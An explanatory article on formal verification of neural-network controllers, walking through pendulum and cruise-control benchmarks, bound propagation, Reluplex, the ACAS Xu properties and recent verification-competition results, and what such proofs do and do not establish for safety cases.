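# What formal verification of learned controllers has proven, and what safety cases for advanced AI need

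## What does it mean to prove something about a learned controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that sets what the machine does next, such as how hard a motor turns, when a car brakes, or how much of a drug a pump releases. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers by hand, as formulas. A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its actions score well on examples or in simulation. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a good score does not formally guarantee anything about the resulting controller.

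Formal verification aims to provide the guarantee through mathematical proof. Engineers already use it for complex hardware and software, but the traditional techniques are hard to apply to policies that are deep neural networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the newer methods that roboticists have developed in response.

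### A pendulum and its controller

An inverted pendulum is one of the simplest systems that a learned controller can run. A ball sits at the top of a light rod, with a hinge at the bottom and a motor in the hinge. Without the motor, the rod falls over. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth round of a friendly competition among verification tools, and one of its twelve benchmark problems is a pendulum of this kind. With θ for the rod's angle from upright, the motion obeys

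θ″ = (g/L) sin θ + (u − cθ′)/(mL²)

where u is the motor's torque, m the ball's mass, L the rod's length, g gravity, c friction, θ′ the angular velocity and θ″ the angular acceleration. The benchmark sets m and L to 0.5, g to 1 and c to 0, which leaves θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8u. Gravity, in the first term, pulls the rod further over, and the motor, in the second, can push it back.

The equation represents the plant, the engineers' word for the system under control. The controller is a small neural network. Every 0.05 seconds it receives the angle and angular velocity and outputs a torque, which stays constant until the next reading. The controller and plant form a closed loop because the torque changes the angle, which in turn affects the next torque.

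Much of the difficulty comes from that loop. An open-loop property describes a single evaluation of the network, without the plant, so proving it doesn't show whether the pendulum falls. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for any braking to prevent a crash. The action that caused the crash came many steps earlier.

### The form of a guarantee

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write a closed loop with outside disturbances as a single rule that turns each state into the next:

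xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t (for the pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), π is the controller and f is the plant. The disturbance wₜ stands for anything that acts on the system without the controller choosing it, such as a gust of wind. A guarantee about the loop then has this form:

for every x₀ in X₀, every wₜ in W and every t up to H, the condition φ(xₜ, t) holds.

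X₀ is the initial set, the starting states the proof covers. W is the range of disturbances, H is the horizon, or length of time covered, and φ is the specification, the precise condition to be proved.

In the pendulum benchmark, the initial set contains every combination of an angle from 1 to 1.175 radians (about 57 to 67 degrees from upright) and an angular velocity from 0 to 0.2. There is no disturbance, and the horizon is one second. The specification requires the angle to stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. Three of the four competing tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that the specification holds, the fastest in 0.6 seconds and the other two in about 4 seconds.

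Other results change one part of this form. Some cover an infinite time horizon. Others concern only the network, so they don't involve time. When disturbances are random, researchers often prove that the property holds with at least a given probability, instead of for every disturbance.

### How a proof differs from a test

Testing means running the closed loop from chosen starting states and checking the outcome. According to Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), engineers usually write a specification, count any violation as a failure, and search in simulation for disturbances that cause one. One failing run is enough to refute a guarantee. In the competition, CROWN-Reach refuted one for a double pendulum with a single run that started with all four state variables at 1.3, the top corner of the initial set.

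Successful runs, however many, don't give the guarantee that a proof does. The set of possible inputs is in effect infinite (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*), and a network that does well on a large sample can still fail between the sampled points. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, when they trained controllers to bring a system back to rest. After the first stage of training, almost every run from the region of interest converged, but they still could not certify anything. They added a second stage, which searches for violations and trains the network to remove them, before using a verifier.

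Proofs and tests can also give different numbers for the same controller. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to swing up a pendulum under random disturbances. It succeeded in every simulated run, while their proof guarantees success with a probability of at least 0.95. The two results are compatible because the simulations estimate the probability from a sample and the proof gives a lower bound on it. Kong and colleagues had chosen that bound in advance as their target.

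A statistical guarantee falls between the two. Kong and colleagues also tried this, on a pendulum controller from earlier work, by checking the conditions of a proof at 100,000 random states instead of everywhere. The check showed, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error, that the conditions hold except on a region that random sampling would hit at most 0.056% of the time. This is weaker than proving that they hold everywhere. The controller is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 0.997 only if the conditions also hold inside that region.

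### Why a verifier may answer "unknown"

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Liu and colleagues call it sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Soundness makes the verifier's output a proof. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

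Completeness is harder to get, because verifiers for closed loops work with sets of states, and the exact sets often have complicated shapes. Verifiers usually replace the exact set with an over-approximation, a simpler set, such as a box, that is certain to contain it. Suppose that after one step the pendulum's possible states form a thin diagonal strip, in which rods that lean further also move more slowly. The smallest box around the strip also contains rods that lean far and move fast, which no real run produces. If the whole box lies in the safe range, then so does every real run, and the proof succeeds. But if a corner of the box lies outside the safe range, the verifier can't determine whether any real run reaches the unsafe part.

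The excess grows with time. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that a network's outputs influence its next inputs, so the excess from each step carries into the next. For example, in the competition's spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the set that CORA computed grew so large over 40 simulated seconds that CORA could prove nothing with it. The problem stayed unsolved for another year.

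Kresse and colleagues define a controller as certified safe to horizon H if the over-approximation of the states the loop can reach contains no unsafe states. A certified controller is therefore safe to that horizon under the modelled dynamics, though an uncertified one may be safe too.

More computation often helps, because tools can split the set of starting states into smaller pieces, which give tighter boxes, and handle each piece separately. CROWN-Reach split the starting states of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, into 1,024 pieces and verified it in just under an hour. CORA verified the same drone in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach returned "unknown", so the result depends on the tool as well as the controller. Verifiers also return "unknown" when they reach their time limit without a result. More computation cannot eliminate "unknown" results altogether, because exact reachability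 is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, which means that no algorithm can settle every case.

### Five kinds of property

Most of what researchers have proved about learned controllers falls under one of five headings.

| Property | What a proof establishes | A version for the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | For every input in a set, the network's output stays within stated limits | The torque stays below a given value at every lean from 57 to 67 degrees |
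| Robustness radius | Any change to the input smaller than a stated size leaves the decision the same | A sensor error below a given size cannot reverse the direction of the push |
| Reachable set | Every state that the closed loop can enter before the horizon lies in a computed region | The angle stays below 1 radian between 0.5 and 1 second |
| Invariant | The closed loop never leaves a set of states once inside it | A rod that comes within a given angle and speed of rest stays within them for ever |
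| Probability bound | Under random disturbances, the closed loop meets its specification with at least a stated probability | The rod swings up in at least 95% of cases |

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, treats tools that verify open-loop properties, such as output bounds and robustness radii, as unable to show that a control system stays safe over time. It also describes reachable-set tools as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because their errors compound, which is slightly too strong. In the scheme of Kresse and colleagues, a safety proof extends to unlimited time if the states computed for one step all lie within those of the step before, because the set has then stopped growing. Probability bounds need a different technique. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) train a second network whose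 checked properties yield a sound lower bound on the chance of success.

### Four questions to ask of a proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A proof can be very strong evidence, but only for the exact statement proved. Whether proofs about pendulums and drones could support a safety case for an advanced AI system therefore depends on exactly what they prove, which we can determine by asking four questions.

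A proof about a learned controller applies to one network with one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. Training can also affect how hard a network is to verify. The competition includes two networks of identical size that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained for robustness and one with standard training. CORA verified the robust network in 2 seconds but took almost 7 minutes on the standard one, which JuliaReach could not verify. None of the competition's networks has more than about a thousand neurons.

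A proof about a learned controller also depends on the model of the world it assumes. Everett notes that a gap usually remains between the models engineers use for design and the systems they deploy. Even small modelling choices can change the result. Three of the tools in the competition modelled the pendulum's controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that the system met its specification. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller as acting continuously, and it found a violation with the same pendulum, network and specification. In a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, the pilot can choose how sharply to follow an instruction to climb or descend. For one initial rate of descent, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system assuming the pilot always picks the middle option, but found a violation assuming the pilot always picks the worst.

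Three tools have verified a controller for an inverted pendulum, but the specification they proved is much weaker than a requirement that the rod stay upright. A rod that leans at 50 degrees from 0.5 to 1 second satisfies it, and so does one that falls over immediately afterwards.

A proof about a learned controller covers only a specified range of conditions. For the pendulum, that range is a ten-degree band of starting angles, a narrow band of speeds and one second of time. Researchers sometimes shrink the range until a proof succeeds. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor once each of six starting coordinates was within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4, which reduced the volume of the starting set to a trillionth of the original. CORA verified a pole balanced on a moving cart after its operators cut the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of its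 volume. The results table gives that entry the same tick as the others, with an asterisk beside the name.

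## What has been proved about the network taken by itself?

An open-loop property, such as a limit on the pendulum's torque, concerns a single evaluation of the network, so errors cannot build up over time. For the most common type of network, an algorithm can in principle decide whether any such property holds, but no algorithm can do this for closed loops in general.

That type consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A unit is called active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it outputs zero. If every unit stayed in one state across the input set, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which would be easy to check. The difficulty comes from units that are active for some inputs and inactive for others.

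### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with one input, two units and one output:

u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification requires u to be at most 1.5. It is, because u is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove that the bound holds without trying every x.

Bound propagation computes ranges for the network's units layer by layer. In the simplest version the ranges are intervals. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. This is a sound over-approximation, but it is too wide to prove the specification. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval propagation can't rule this out because it treats the two units' inputs as independent.

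Branch-and-bound deals with the excess by cutting the problem into pieces and bounding each one. Here a single cut at x = 0 is enough:

- For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so u lies in [0, 1].
- For x in [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so u lies in [0, 1].

Together the pieces give the exact range, [0, 1], and the specification holds. If one piece had still been too wide, the verifier would have cut it again.

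Better bounds reduce the number of cuts. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves u ≤ 1, without any cuts. These linear bounds also leave gaps in deeper networks, so verifiers combine them with branching. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools in this annual contest are converging on that combination, run on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the lines to make the final bounds as tight as it can.

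A verifier can split the problem into cases by input range or by unit. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values in a small image produces a number of boxes with 925 digits. For larger ReLU networks, a tool such as PyRAT therefore splits by unit, with one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. In the small example, both methods make the same split because ReLU(x) switches at x = 0.

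### How Reluplex decides a question exactly

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that searches exhaustively for a counterexample, so a search that ends without finding one proves the property.

Reluplex represents each unit in the network with two variables, one for the sum it receives and one for the value it passes on. The weights supply linear equations between these variables, and the input region and the negated specification supply upper and lower limits. Without the ReLUs, this problem could be solved with the simplex method, a standard procedure that either finds values satisfying a set of linear constraints or shows that none exist. Reluplex adds rules that let a unit's two variables temporarily violate the ReLU relation between them and correct the violation later.

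Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the small network above. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a u between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, which is too low for u, so it raises u to 0.5. The units' outputs no longer add up to u, so it raises the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5. A ReLU with an input of 0 must output 0, so Reluplex raises that unit's input to 0.5 as well. The equations then force x to be 0.5 and the other unit's input to be −0.5, which correctly gives an output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is an input of the kind they were looking for.

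Repairs alone might never end, so once Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem and treats the unit's active and inactive cases separately. Splitting on every unit of a 300-unit network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, each split narrows the limits on other variables, which often fixes other units as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the rest.

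This made a large difference. On eight simple questions about two aircraft-control networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. The method is exact in theory, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

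### What NP-completeness says

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding such questions about ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Here, anyone can quickly check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output.

To show that finding one can be hard, they translated another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions of the form "q₁ or q₂ or q₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can represent a condition:

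y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the y's for all n conditions. The original problem has a solution exactly when some input brings the total to n. (A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no such method exists. But this result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Trained networks need not resemble 3-SAT problems, and even those problems can be manageable at a modest size. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with between 2 and 100 variables. Three tools solved all of them. PyRAT found a solution for each of the 50 problems that had one, but proved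 only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its prototype networks have become the field's standard test. The system watches a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. (The collision-avoidance benchmark described earlier is a different system, which tells pilots to climb or descend.)

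Developers had stored the rules in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to raise concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. They replaced it with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs and computes a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

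Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and used Reluplex to check them. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex returned an answer.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
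| 2. In the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5 hours |
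| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Refuted on 1 | 11 hours |
| 9. If the last advisory was "weak right" and an intruder is nearby, the next is "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 hours |
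| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" (a different network from property 6) | Proved on 1 | 5.5 hours |

Of 171 checks, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The computation took about ten days, not counting the timeouts.

The refutations differ in importance. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to remove it by retraining.

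None of the ten properties covers whether two aircraft that follow the advice will avoid colliding, and other researchers later found collisions when they combined the network with a model of the aircraft's motion.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. The 2025 competition used the same ten properties but ran the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled every check, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1, whereas α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds, including about six for start-up. Graphics processors explain only part of the gain, because nnenum proved the property on almost every network in under four seconds without one. α,β-CROWN also found a counterexample to property 7, which Reluplex had left open, almost as soon as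 it had started up.

### Other properties of single networks

Property 1 of ACAS Xu is an output bound, since it limits a score over a region of inputs. Another output bound comes from a competition benchmark of networks that predict settings for an electric power grid. It requires that the predictions not break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance when demand varies. α,β-CROWN proved this bound in 58 of 69 cases, refuted it in 5 and left 6 open. A third bound applies to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and requires its output to stay within a band around that of a simpler, linear controller. α,β-CROWN and five other tools confirmed this in 59 of 60 cases.

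Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same decision for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every change up to 0.1, the largest they tried. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. The largest δ for which the network is robust at that input therefore lies between these values, and more tests could narrow the range. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version that covers all inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks, because the proof requires two linked copies of the network and the search can't be limited to a small region.

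Robustness proofs exist for language too. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units uses the list to answer questions such as whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. Each set of inputs is the smallest box around the lists for variants of a sentence, made by rephrasing it or introducing typing errors. α,β-CROWN proved that the classification is constant across the box in 433 cases and refuted it in the other 647. These proofs cover the small classifier but not the language model in front of it. A box may also leave out a rephrasing that nobody generated, or contain points that no sentence produces.

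Monotonicity means that a larger input must lead to a larger output, so checking it requires comparing two runs of the network. Networks that help databases estimate the size of a query's result should have this property, and the 2025 competition checked it for several of them. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a new file format that can express properties involving several runs of the same network. The format came with a set of 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks.

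If-then rules require a particular output or range of outputs whenever the inputs meet certain conditions. Most of the ACAS Xu properties have this form. The aerospace company Collins supplied a benchmark that combines if-then rules with robustness and monotonicity for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 cases, proving the property in 39 and refuting it in 23.

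Some benchmarks build a model of the plant into the network, so that one evaluation of the network covers one step of the closed loop. Open-loop verifiers then check certificates of stability or safety. These certificates belong with the proofs for unlimited time.

### How large the networks are

The table gives network sizes for several 2025 benchmarks and the results Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN. The inputs listed are those that can vary within a specification.

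| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Two-level lattice networks (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
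| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Many of the answers are refutations. Across the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and refuted 1,082. For the traffic-sign networks, it proved no properties and in 43 of 45 cases found a change to the image that caused a misclassification.

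The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July and included 3,618 checks on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, Vibecheck came second and PyRAT came third. Vibecheck is a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ladner and colleagues still list VGG16 as the network with the most parameters.

### Why the parameter count is a poor guide

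α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16 but left more than a third of the vision transformer questions open, even though VGG16 has roughly two thousand times as many parameters. This is partly because the organisers kept only the difficult transformer questions, leaving out every one that a standard attack could refute or a basic method could prove. Each transformer question also had a limit of 100 seconds, whereas the 18 VGG16 questions in 2026 shared six hours, an average of 20 minutes each.

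Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, each of which needs its own bounds. The benchmark's creators had already made these transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, far fewer than state-of-the-art vision systems do.

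The VGG16 questions are also narrower than the network's size suggests. They concern changes to the pixels of particular images, and some allow only one pixel to change. When inputs can vary only slightly, most units stay either active or inactive, and these units add almost no work for the verifier. In the small network from the beginning of this section, for example, ReLU(x) is always active and ReLU(−x) is always inactive for x between 0.2 and 1, so plain intervals give the exact answer without a cut.

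Reluplex's running time rises quickly as the region grows. For one network and one of the five inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, proving robustness took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and 4 hours for 0.1. Properties 3 and 7 of ACAS Xu show a similar contrast. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and flying fast towards the aircraft. Its region has about one forty-millionth the volume of property 7's, which includes every distance, angle and speed in the system's range. Reluplex proved property 3 on all 42 networks it tried, in 11 minutes each on average, but never finished property 7.

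The number of inputs affects how hard a network is to verify, separately from the number of parameters. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 cases. The benchmark for the taxiing aircraft also keeps the number of inputs small. The real controller reads a camera image, but the benchmark adds a network that generates the image, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for variation in the surroundings. This makes verification much easier, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

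Even when two networks compute exactly the same function, one can be harder to verify than the other. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units switch within the region of interest, without changing any output. The 2025 competition included 220 checks from a benchmark made by applying ReluSplitter to ACAS Xu and other networks, and α,β-CROWN did not solve 49 of them.

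## What has been proved about controllers in action over a limited time?

Proving that a pendulum stays up or a car stops in time requires analyzing the network and the plant together. The usual method is reachability analysis, which computes an over-approximation of the states the closed loop can reach within the time horizon and checks that set against the specification.

### One control step

The pendulum's motion obeys θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8u, and its controller chooses a new torque u every 0.05 seconds. A reachability tool repeats four operations:

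1. Enclose the possible states in a set. At the start, this is the box with angles from 1 to 1.175 and angular velocities from 0 to 0.2.
2. Bound the controller's output over that set, using the methods for networks on their own. Suppose the torque turns out to lie between −0.6 and −0.5.
3. Push the set through the plant's equation until the controller acts again. With that torque, the angular acceleration lies between −3.13 and −2.14. After 0.05 seconds, the angle is therefore between 0.996 and 1.183 and the angular velocity between −0.157 and 0.093.
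4. Check the new set against the specification, and start again from it.

Twenty rounds cover the benchmark's one second. Because the rod moves continuously, the tool must also enclose the states between readings.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains why this procedure is sound. The first set contains every starting state. If the set for one step contains every state possible at that step, the set for the next step contains every state possible at the next step, because adding extra states to a set cannot remove any of the states that follow from it. By induction, every real run stays within the computed sets.

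### Why the sets grow

However, the extra states also have successors, which can make a stable loop look unstable. For example, suppose a loop has a single state x, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. Each step halves x, so the loop soon settles close to zero.

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and the tool calculates with intervals. The controller's output u then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The computed range is too wide because the interval calculation includes the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, although the controller's output at x = 1 is −0.5. Each further step multiplies the computed range by 1.5. After ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58, while the true range is about −0.001 to 0.001.

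A tool can avoid this by keeping the formula that links u to x. Substituting u = −x/2 gives x + u = x/2, which is exact. Real networks and plants are nonlinear, so tools keep an approximate formula and add an interval for the error. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes that also preserve relations between variables. These methods slow the growth considerably but do not stop it.

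Xie and Alanwar measured this growth on TORA, a competition benchmark in which a controller steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight inside it. They widened the starting range to 82 times its published size and compared standard Taylor polynomials with a tighter method of their own. The two methods gave sets of nearly the same width for the first five steps. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide as the other by step 7 and 3.6 times by step 9. At step 10 its width reached 196 and the proof failed. The tighter method's set stayed within a width of 16, which was still about eight times the true width.

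### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set keeps the errors smaller, but the number of pieces can grow quickly. In the one-variable loop, interval arithmetic needs 58 pieces to keep the computed range between −1 and 1 after ten steps, which takes little computation. If a system had four variables and each had to be split into 58 parts, there would be 58⁴ pieces, or about 11 million.

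Halving the range of each of n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, which is 4 for a pendulum with two variables and 4,096 for a system with twelve. Halving every range again gives 16 pieces for the pendulum and almost 17 million for the larger system.

Tools limit the number of pieces by splitting the starting set only along the dimensions where it helps most. The quadrotor's starting set varies in six dimensions. CROWN-Reach split three of them into eight parts each and one into two, and left the other two whole, which made 1,024 pieces. Splitting all six into eight parts each would have made 262,144.

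The number of pieces also depends on the tool and the network. On one TORA controller, JuliaReach used 240 pieces and took 66 seconds, while CROWN-Reach used 12 and took 3 seconds. For the robot that steers around an obstacle, CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces with the conventionally trained network and 25 with the one trained for robustness.

### A car behind a braking car

The competition's cruise-control benchmark shows what a successful proof covers. A car with a learned controller follows another car, which suddenly brakes. Each car has a position, a speed v and an acceleration a, and the acceleration changes according to

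a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where c is the commanded acceleration. The last term represents air drag. The other two make the car's acceleration approach the commanded value over roughly a second instead of jumping to it. For the lead car, c is fixed at −2. For the following car, a network with five layers of 20 units chooses c every 0.1 seconds. It receives the car's speed, the gap, the difference between the two speeds, and two constants: a target speed of 30 and a desired time gap of 1.4 seconds.

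The benchmark does not state units of distance, but metres fit the numbers. The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second (about 108 km/h) and the lead car at 32 to 32.2. The gap between them starts at 79 to 100 metres. The specification requires the gap to stay at or above 10 + 1.4v metres for five seconds, where v is the following car's speed. The required gap is about 52 metres at the start, so the car begins with at least 26 metres to spare.

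All four tools proved that the specification holds, each taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. The proofs cover every combination of starting positions and speeds in those ranges and all 50 of the controller's decisions.

The five-second horizon makes the specification easy to meet, though. The lead car slows only from 32 to about 23 metres per second in that time. Solving the equations for the least favourable start shows that a controller could pass by always commanding zero acceleration. The following car would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, when the required gap is 52. If the lead car kept braking, the following car would be closer than the required gap before the seventh second and would crash after about ten. The verified network may well brake in time, but the proof does not establish this, and a proof without a time limit needs a different method.

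The proof also covers only one manoeuvre, in which the lead car brakes at about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity while the gap is still large. It does not cover harder braking, braking from a gap of 55 metres, a third car cutting in, or an error in the measured distance.

### The results of the 2026 competition

Each of the other eleven benchmarks also has a small network, a plant with known equations, a box of starting states and a short horizon. The networks have at most about 1,000 neurons, 5 hidden layers and 12 inputs, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The table omits immrax because that tool models the controller as acting continuously, so its results are for slightly different systems. "All three" means CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach.

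| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | Specification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | Keep a safe gap behind a braking car | All three proved it |
| TORA, first controller | 4 | 20 s (20) | Keep every variable between −2 and 2 | All three proved it |
| TORA, two other controllers | 4 | 5 s (10) | Reach a goal region | All three proved it for both |
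| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s (50) | Reach a small goal region | All three proved it |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s (10) | Stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft | Proved in 3 cases, refuted in 5 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | Keep the angle between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s onwards | All three proved it |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | Keep angles and velocities between −1.7 and 2 | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
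| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s (20) | Keep angles and velocities between −1.5 and 1.5 | All three refuted it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | Keep sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 | All three refuted it |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30) | Avoid an unsafe region | All three proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | Bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
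| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | Stay below a speed limit that rises with distance | Open |
| Navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s (30) | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for both; JuliaReach for the robust one |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | Hold the cart and pole almost still from 8 s onwards | Open; CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |

The competition contains 23 checks if each VerticalCAS case and each controller is counted separately. At least one tool proved the specification in 14 of them and refuted it in 7, which leaves 2 open.

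### What the refutations mean

CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical error and does not prove the violation by itself.

The airplane controller, which commands three forces and three turning moments in a simplified model of flight, failed this way. JuliaReach started the airplane with every variable at the top of its starting range, where the three angles already equal the largest value allowed. The airplane drifted too far sideways within 0.7 seconds.

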